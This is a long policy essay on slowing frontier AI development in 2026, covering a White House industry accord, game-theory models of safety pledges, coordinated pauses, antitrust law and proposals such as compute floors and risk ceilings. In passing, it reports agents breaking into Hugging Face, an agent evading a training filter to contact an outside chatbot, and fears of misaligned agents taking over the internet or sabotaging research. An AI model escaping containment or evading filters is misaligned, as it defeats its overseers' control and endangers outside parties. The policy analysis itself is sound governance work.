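The 2023 pledges had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them, so the external auditor is an improvement, but each company can choose its own. The Indian newspaper Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, a weak control could pass the audit.

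The accord also sets no capability threshold at which a company must delay or stop, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. It had no deadline and no penalty when Trump signed it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Microsoft and Amazon signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments but not the accord, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

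More than two months later, the companies agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of Trump's AI task force met them on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. These dates now give outsiders something to check, such as whether each company has an auditor by 1 January. But the companies may hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready, and CNA reported no penalty for missing a date.

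### Punishing only those who break a pledge

A government might respond to weak pledges by punishing all risky conduct, whether or not a company has promised to avoid it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this with punishing only companies that break a pledge. It uses an evolutionary game, in which players tend to copy the most successful strategies.

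In each race, two teams compete for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe team skips them and advances *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Leaving aside the small costs and profits along the way, two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they reach it *s* times as fast and each keeps its half with probability 1 − *r*. They do better than two safe teams if *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, they do better whenever the risk of disaster is below one third.

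Unsafe conduct spreads well beyond that point, because an unsafe team beats a safe one to the whole prize. Suppose that a team is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent. An unsafe team can win the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Being unsafe is then more profitable if

*s*(1 − *r*)(1 + ½) > ½, which gives *r* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

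At the same speed, the limit is about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but competition makes them unsafe.

An authority can correct excessive risk-taking by slowing down every unsafe team. But this may also suppress risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, which the model counts as beneficial innovation, and nobody knows the true risk of a new technology in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let two teams agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a team accepts and then cheats, the other team or an outside institution can punish it by reducing its speed. A team that openly refuses goes unpunished, but it gains no head start because teams willing to pledge also skip precautions when they face it.

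When the risk is low, teams that refuse to pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the range where competition leads teams to take too much risk, most teams pledge, keep their word and punish those that break theirs. At higher risks, teams act safely without a pledge. Punishing only teams that break a voluntary pledge works better than punishing all unsafe conduct in two cases. When the risk is low and punishment is powerful, punishing all unsafe conduct stifles useful work. When the risk is intermediate and teams lose a lot by punishing others, it leaves a good deal of unsafe conduct. An authority that knew the risk was high and could punish effectively would have much less reason to wait for companies to volunteer.

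The model's most doubtful assumption is that a disaster harms only the team that causes it. That assumption is why a 30% risk can be acceptable in the model. Hugging Face had taken no risk when OpenAI's agents broke into it, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the winner's disaster harms everyone. Once outsiders bear some of the losses, the range in which skipping precautions benefits society shrinks, and for a catastrophe it may disappear. Leaving companies unpunished because they never signed a commitment would then be a serious gap.

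Actual pledges also lack the features that make pledges work in the model. A team in the model can tell when its partner has cheated, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that eleven companies were protecting their weights as promised. Punishment in the model slows a cheating team, as losing access to chips might slow a real company, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord contains any penalty. Anthropic's old footnote made its promise depend on what its rivals did, but those rivals had promised it nothing in return. Companies can also rewrite their pledges during the race, which teams in the model cannot do. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce safety agreements. A contract would let one developer sue another for cheating, and neither could change the terms alone.

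## Agreements between developers and competition law

A contract to slow down has to define when the developers must stop and who decides whether they may start again. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of GovAI address both questions. In their scheme, when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, all the others stop similar work.

### How a coordinated pause would work

Suppose that a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The scheme has five steps:

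1. The developer or an outside tester evaluates the model for dangerous capabilities, and the model fails.
2. The developer stops training that model and others like it. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer itself, from a public statement or from a third party, and they stop work on similar models too.
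4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. The developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be more demanding than the threshold that started the pause.

This scheme stops developers only after a specific danger appears, and only from working on models like the one that failed, whereas a general moratorium stops everyone on a chosen date. That makes the scheme less disruptive, but Alaga and Schuett leave open which result counts as a failure and how similar two models must be. A rival with an almost finished product would have a strong incentive to claim that its model was different. The tests may also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were.

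Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to start and end a pause.

| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who checks compliance | Who ends the pause | How a developer could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Only whistleblowers and outside critics | Each developer | Ignore the pressure or run weak tests |
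| Agreement | A developer whose model fails an outside test and who must notify the others | The other developers | The developers together | Keep working and pay the penalty |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Break the contract or train models to pass the tests |
| Law | A regulator, after a developer reports a failed test | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Hide a result or lobby for lax enforcement |

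The voluntary version could start immediately, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. An agreement adds penalties, although courts can rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer about to release a very profitable model might choose to pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. They also suggest that cloud providers could stop serving a developer that ignores a pause.

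A leading developer could raise a false alarm to trigger a pause that holds back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. A shared auditor makes this harder because it applies the same tests to everyone. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept, though they think the law should eventually require pauses. Companies would still have to trust the auditor with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. Unless the law required pauses, a developer that refused to take part could keep working.

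Even a pause that everyone observes may not slow progress much, because developers could keep improving their methods with small models, then make a sudden leap when they return to large ones. Alaga and Schuett's best guess in 2023 was that worries about China catching up during an American pause were overblown. They expected pauses to be too short, and thought that Chinese companies had limited access to advanced chips and less incentive to build frontier models. Their guess is much less reassuring now that the gap between American and Chinese companies is narrower.

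### Promises that depend on rivals

The conditional commitments in a pausing agreement can change the game between developers. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side is tempted to race alone. If each has to match the other, neither can race alone, and they must choose between mutual restraint, worth 3, and a mutual race, worth only 2. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and cannot back out of its promise.

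The wording also matters, because if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without ever stopping. Each could instead promise to stop on a set date if the other has signed the same promise by then. An outside body could confirm the signatures and announce the date. However, each competitor named in the condition gains a veto, because its refusal to sign releases everyone else.

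In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. These conditions are sensible, because a pause that left out a close rival could give that rival the lead, but they are so demanding that Anthropic may never have to act on its offer.

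OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This promise depends on a rival's progress rather than its restraint. It could remove the temptation to cut safety near the end of the race, when a close follower might otherwise take the greatest risks. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was close enough and careful enough, and the promise requires nothing from the rival in return.

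### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Developers paused some work in 2026, but each acted alone. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, as Nolan reported. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, it also paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

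Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that had evaded a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

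These pauses show that a company will stop temporarily when its own systems alarm it, but not that it would stop because a rival had built something dangerous, which Alaga and Schuett's third step requires. By mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

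On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to turn such restraint into a plan for the whole industry. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weaker models of the time. But he thought that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

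His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
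3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this matched only the first step, and that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about agents that escape during testing, as those at Hugging Face did.

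The first step was probably the easiest to match because developers can let evaluators in without delaying anything. It could still make later promises more credible, since the evaluators would see whether a training run had stopped. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei now proposed legislation that would require such evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This fits his September essay, which sought slower progress rather than a halt, but it makes Anthropic's conditional offer from June harder to rely on.

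### Why an agreed delay may be illegal

Companies in a cartel can raise prices by agreeing to produce less. Courts and regulators that enforce competition law (antitrust law in the US) are therefore very suspicious of agreements between rivals to restrict output. A joint decision by AI developers to delay a model looks a lot like such an agreement.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat price-fixing and plain restrictions on output as illegal *per se*, without examining the justification. Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement could be illegal *per se*.

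Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, but a company that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

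The features that make a pause effective, such as a promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Felstead sees little legal risk in purely voluntary pauses, because a company that decides alone has not made an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a contract between rivals, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

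Companies can face a lawsuit before they sign anything. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the essay and the public replies by Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They may struggle to show that a few supportive posts amount to a binding understanding, particularly as Musk doubted that research would slow. But the case gives companies a reason to avoid even discussing a slowdown, because a losing defendant can be made to pay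 three times the damage it caused.

An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that even communication about plans to pause could violate it. Article 101 allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that the restriction is indispensable. The EU's top competition official has argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

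### What companies can share, and what would need new law

Companies have much more freedom to share information about dangers than to agree on how fast to develop AI. In 2014, the federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this statement as a model for AI. The statement covers technical matters such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. One developer could therefore probably warn another that a type of training makes agents try to escape, but offering to delay its next model until March if the other did the same would be legally risky. Felstead wrote in an earlier article for Lawfare that cooperation requiring access to unreleased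 models falls between these cases.

Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Developers could make their promises to pause independently, and report a dangerous capability without saying what they or anyone else should do about it. An auditor could pass on the warning so that the companies never speak to each other. But these precautions also weaken the commitment, because a company that has never discussed a pause with its rivals has less reason to expect them to pause too.

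This difference between sharing warnings and agreeing on speed explains much of the dispute over whether companies need an antitrust exemption. Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, answered that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety cooperation. Lehane and Kanter may well be right about safety talks, but whether rivals may legally agree to limit the growth of their models is a separate question.

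Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies would help most quickly. The agencies once had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which listed types of agreement they would normally not challenge, but the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 but had not issued any by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. A company can also describe a specific plan to the department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But neither a meeting nor guidance stops a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing.

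A **statutory exemption** could give firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* described the bill in September, and Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that it had been added to Congress's annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help developers warn each other but would not let them agree to stop. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

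The government could instead sponsor a voluntary agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the president do this for national defence, and it gives companies an antitrust defence for what they do under the agreement. Officials would oversee the talks, so the companies would not be making rules in private. However, the act is mainly a means of securing supplies, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. The White House accord commits companies to internal controls and audits but not to a common pace, so it does not solve this problem.

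Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain capability level, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy.

### Safety agreement or cartel

The companies asking for permission to cooperate would profit from keeping competitors out of the market. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the regulations would raise barriers against new competitors and the exemption would make this worse. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies, protected by an antitrust waiver, should not write the rules for such an important technology. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,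 Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

AI Central explains how a safety standard could serve a cartel. A company that helps set the threshold for releasing a type of model also influences when its competitors may release theirs. If the leading companies agreed on a test that costs $50 million to run, they might pay for it easily, while a smaller company with an equally safe model could not afford to enter the market.

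A pause could also make the leading developers richer. They could keep selling their existing models while spending less on training new ones, and customers would have no better product to switch to. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is less vulnerable to this than most because developers also have to restrict access to similar models already on sale. Companies that wanted to profit from a pause would leave out this restriction. Regulators should therefore look closely at any proposal that stops future models but spares current ones, though such a pause may sometimes be justified.

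The danger may be real even if companies have selfish motives. Amodei may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also run a company that would benefit from weaker competition. Regulators can reduce the risk of abuse by setting conditions on any agreement. The agreement should not cover prices or customers, independent testers should decide when a pause starts and ends, and new companies should be able to join on the same terms. With an expiry date, members would have to justify the restriction again to renew it.

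The hardest problem for an agreement to slow down is how to treat developers that don't join. Alaga and Schuett advise members not to retaliate against them, because antitrust law exists to prevent groups of market leaders from punishing smaller rivals. But a capable developer that can keep working without penalty may overtake the members while they wait. Private companies cannot safely solve this problem, but a government can require every developer in its territory to slow down.

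## Government rules that slow every domestic developer

If the law slows every developer in a country at once, each keeps roughly the same position relative to the others, and no company loses customers at home by being the first to act cautiously.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models a race in which each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. A common limit on the share of compute that each company puts into research would stretch this to 69 months, while restraint by a single company would achieve much less. The contest for commercial leadership explains about 65% of the difference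 in risk between racing and the common limit if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. The rest comes from the harm that each company's speed does to others.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of AI companies wrote in a letter published on 28 July 2026 that competition discourages countries as well as companies from slowing down unilaterally. They therefore want the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

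The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison blogged about it. Besides Dario Amodei, the signatories included Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request therefore had support from company leaders as well as staff, but it was easy to support because it committed no company to anything and did not specify what the tools should be.

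About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026): a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for harmless uses, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group put the options together in less than a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding, but would not combine the compute shares with the limit on research models. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

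### A temporary pause

A pause would stop companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors would only need to check that no chips were training or improving a model. However, companies could generate training data before the pause, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models during it. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

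A pause slows progress at the level of capability AI has reached when the pause begins, but companies can make up some of the lost time afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not companies are using it for research, so they would have four times as much after a year's pause. A year's pause at the start of the 18-month period would delay its end by only about five months, because companies would move through the later stages faster.

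If the danger comes mainly from running powerful models, this rush reduces it, because companies spend less time at each stage. Gan finds that an early pause could then lower the total risk slightly even if safety research achieved nothing, while a pause beginning after about month 13 would raise it. But he assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on how quickly the next one follows. If people need time to understand one model before they build a stronger one, the rush could increase the risk.

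### Compute floors

The second option lets development continue with much less compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

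The 70% floor for customers would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. That developer would have to raise its customers' share from at most 27% to 70%.

Auditors with access similar to a privileged employee's would check how companies used their chips. A company might try to evade the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data and send it back, or by training on its customers' conversations with its models. The AI Futures Project would ban both. It also expects companies to disguise capability research as safety research, and doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart, since much research serves both purposes. It would therefore make companies publish the results and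 most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

Publication would discourage companies from using their best algorithms in safety experiments, because rivals could read about them. Companies might then learn little from the research about their most advanced models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raising it once auditors have learned which details companies may keep secret.

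Floors slow progress by less than they cut the compute for capability research. In Gan's scenario, companies normally put half their compute into capability research, and its speed rises with the square root of that compute. Cutting the share to 5%, a tenth of the usual amount, therefore cuts the speed to about a third. Because total compute keeps growing, the 18-month period would lengthen only to about 33 months on his formula. If the published safety research also advanced capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the period would last about 28 months. Most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have it later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

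### Older models for AI research

The third option would slow the later stages more. Companies could use a model to do or assist with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would barely slow research when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as the latest one. It would slow research considerably when AI is rapidly improving itself, since the older model would be much weaker. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

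The rule also delays when a new model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give everyone else more time to prepare.

Auditors would have to record when each model finished training and examine its activity to decide what counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A commenter on the project's post objected that it would be hard to say when training ends. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so a company could claim that a recently improved model was an old one. The commenter also worried that companies would build more capable models without learning from experience whether the models behaved well.

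### A risk ceiling

The last option is to cap the estimated risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to the companies would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The regulator would average their estimates, weighting each assessor the same way for every company, and require each company to stay below a ceiling. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example.

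The figure rests on three assumptions: that the dangerous period lasts 18 months, that three companies are at the frontier, and that this regime could cut the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Risks that accumulate over time do not simply add up, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The accumulated risk *H* that gives a 40% chance of catastrophe satisfies

1 − e^(−*H*) = 0.40, which gives *H* = −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51.

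Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51 divided by 54 is about 0.0095, or roughly 1% per company per month.

But the ceiling is meant to lengthen the period. If it added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and the average would have to fall to about 0.6%. Three companies that each ran a steady 1% monthly risk for 30 months would together have a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even the original figure is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

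A ceiling mostly slows the later stages, when models are most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company has no effect until month 13 of 18. A ceiling also rewards precautions that the other options do not. A company that caught its model trying to escape could withdraw that model and keep working on others. A company that chose a slower but safer design could be allowed to advance.

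The weakness is that nobody can measure the risk. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can at least count the chips a company uses for research, but an assessor's bias is very hard to prove. Assessors who look only at the coming months may also give companies little credit for safety research whose benefits come years later.

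The ceiling might also take far longer to satisfy than the regulator expects. In Gan's scenario, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling if safety research had achieved nothing, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if companies used all their compute for it, this would take about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available if the country can accept a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A government that fears a foreign rival may find a ceiling, which fixes the risk but lets the delay grow, harder to accept than compute floors, which fix the delay but leave the risk uncertain.

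### Authority and access

The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could require companies to slow down immediately, with almost no preparation. One reader of its post replied that no existing federal statute mentions compute shares or capability limits. This reader estimated that a new law and the rules to apply it would take four to six years, by which time AI might already have automated software engineering. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that officials had already restricted models without a law written for that purpose. Both may be right, since a government can improvise a short pause in an emergency more easily than set up years of audits.

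All four options also depend on outsiders being able to inspect the companies. METR's access to Anthropic's systems is voluntary, and a commenter warned that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access when an audit threatened to delay training. Banks cannot legally refuse their examiners in this way, and AI auditors would need a similar legal right of access.

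### Slowing down while a foreign rival does not

A domestic rule solves the problem only among the companies it covers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. It argues that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called *distillation*, and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

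Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. After the leader halts, the follower closes the gap through its own research, which advances at a steady speed, and by copying, which removes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap each month. Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time in months is then

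*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If it has made 3.9 times as much progress by copying as by its own research, and it copies about 13% of the gap each month, then *T*, the time it takes to catch up, is ln(4.9) divided by 0.13, or about 12 months. That is twice its original lag, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and its own research provides only a fifth of its original speed. If it had kept pace without copying, it would catch up in six months.

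Gan takes the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates and works out how much copying they imply, so his formula does not prove that the United States has a year to spare. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a four-month lead implies that the follower copied 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Gan has no direct measurement of this share. The formula is more useful for showing what could lengthen the catch-up time. In his fuller model, in which research accelerates, halving the rate of copying adds about three months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, adds a little over one. This supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that American companies improve their security while they slow down.

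A rule that slows the leading country can raise the risk of a catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. When Gan ignores the follower, a risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a limit on the age of research models lowers it to 68%. When he includes a follower that races, both rules raise the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The table gives his results for several rules under two assumptions about what happens once one country completes the most advanced AI.

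| Rule for the leader while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors of 70% and 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on the age of research models | 87% | 97% |
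| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |

The ceiling and the age limit do badly in the middle column because they slow the leader late, when its models are already very capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries run highly dangerous systems at once. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come at this late stage, so its preferred timing could backfire if China did not slow down too. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the risk without delaying the leader.

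The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If it cannot, the ceiling is no longer worse than no rule and the age limit is slightly better, but every rule in the table leaves at least an 86% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes the 75% risk at full speed, and a follower whose safety research makes half as much progress as the leader's normally does. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the real risk, but they show that a rule's effect at home can differ from its effect on the world.

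The follower also limits how far the leader can slow down. With no foreign rival, Gan's model yields a common rule that would put only 0.06% of compute into capability research and leave a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the leader slowed this much and the follower raced, the follower would overtake it in about 14 months. The best constant share he finds that keeps the leader ahead is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe with the usual amount of safety research. More than half of that risk comes from the follower, which the leader's domestic rules do not bind.

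## Dividing duties between governments and companies

A law that slows developers leaves open who tests the models, who decides that one is too dangerous, and who pays if that decision is wrong. The companies have the models and most of the people who understand them, but they profit when a model is judged safe. Governments can compel companies to act and punish them, and they have the classified intelligence about weapons and hackers required for some tests, but few officials have trained a frontier model.

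The six duties to assign are setting the standards, testing models against them, deciding whether to release each model, protecting its weights against theft, reporting incidents, and paying for any harm. The table shows who would hold each duty under four arrangements.

| Duty | Company self-policing with audits | Licensed private evaluators | State agency that can block release | Public-private or state-run project |
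|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Each company | The government sets a minimum and evaluators design tests | The agency | The governments in the project |
| Testing models | The company, with an auditor it hires | A licensed evaluator | The agency or testers it appoints | Project staff, preferably with separate inspectors |
| Deciding on release | The company | The company, unless the evaluator withholds approval | The agency | The project's governing board |
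| Securing models | The company | The company, with checks by the evaluator | The company, to the agency's standard | The project, with state security services |
| Reporting incidents | The company, largely as it chooses | The company and the evaluator | The company, to the agency | The project, to its member governments |
| Paying for harm | The company, if courts find it liable | The company, its insurer and perhaps the evaluator | The company and its insurer | Mostly taxpayers, unless the companies remain liable |

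The White House accord is an example of self-policing with audits. Most existing laws combine parts of several columns.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has some of the broadest powers over frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But developers do not need approval before a release, so the Commission will usually deal with a model that people already use. The Act also covers models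 on the market much more clearly than models that a company uses only internally.

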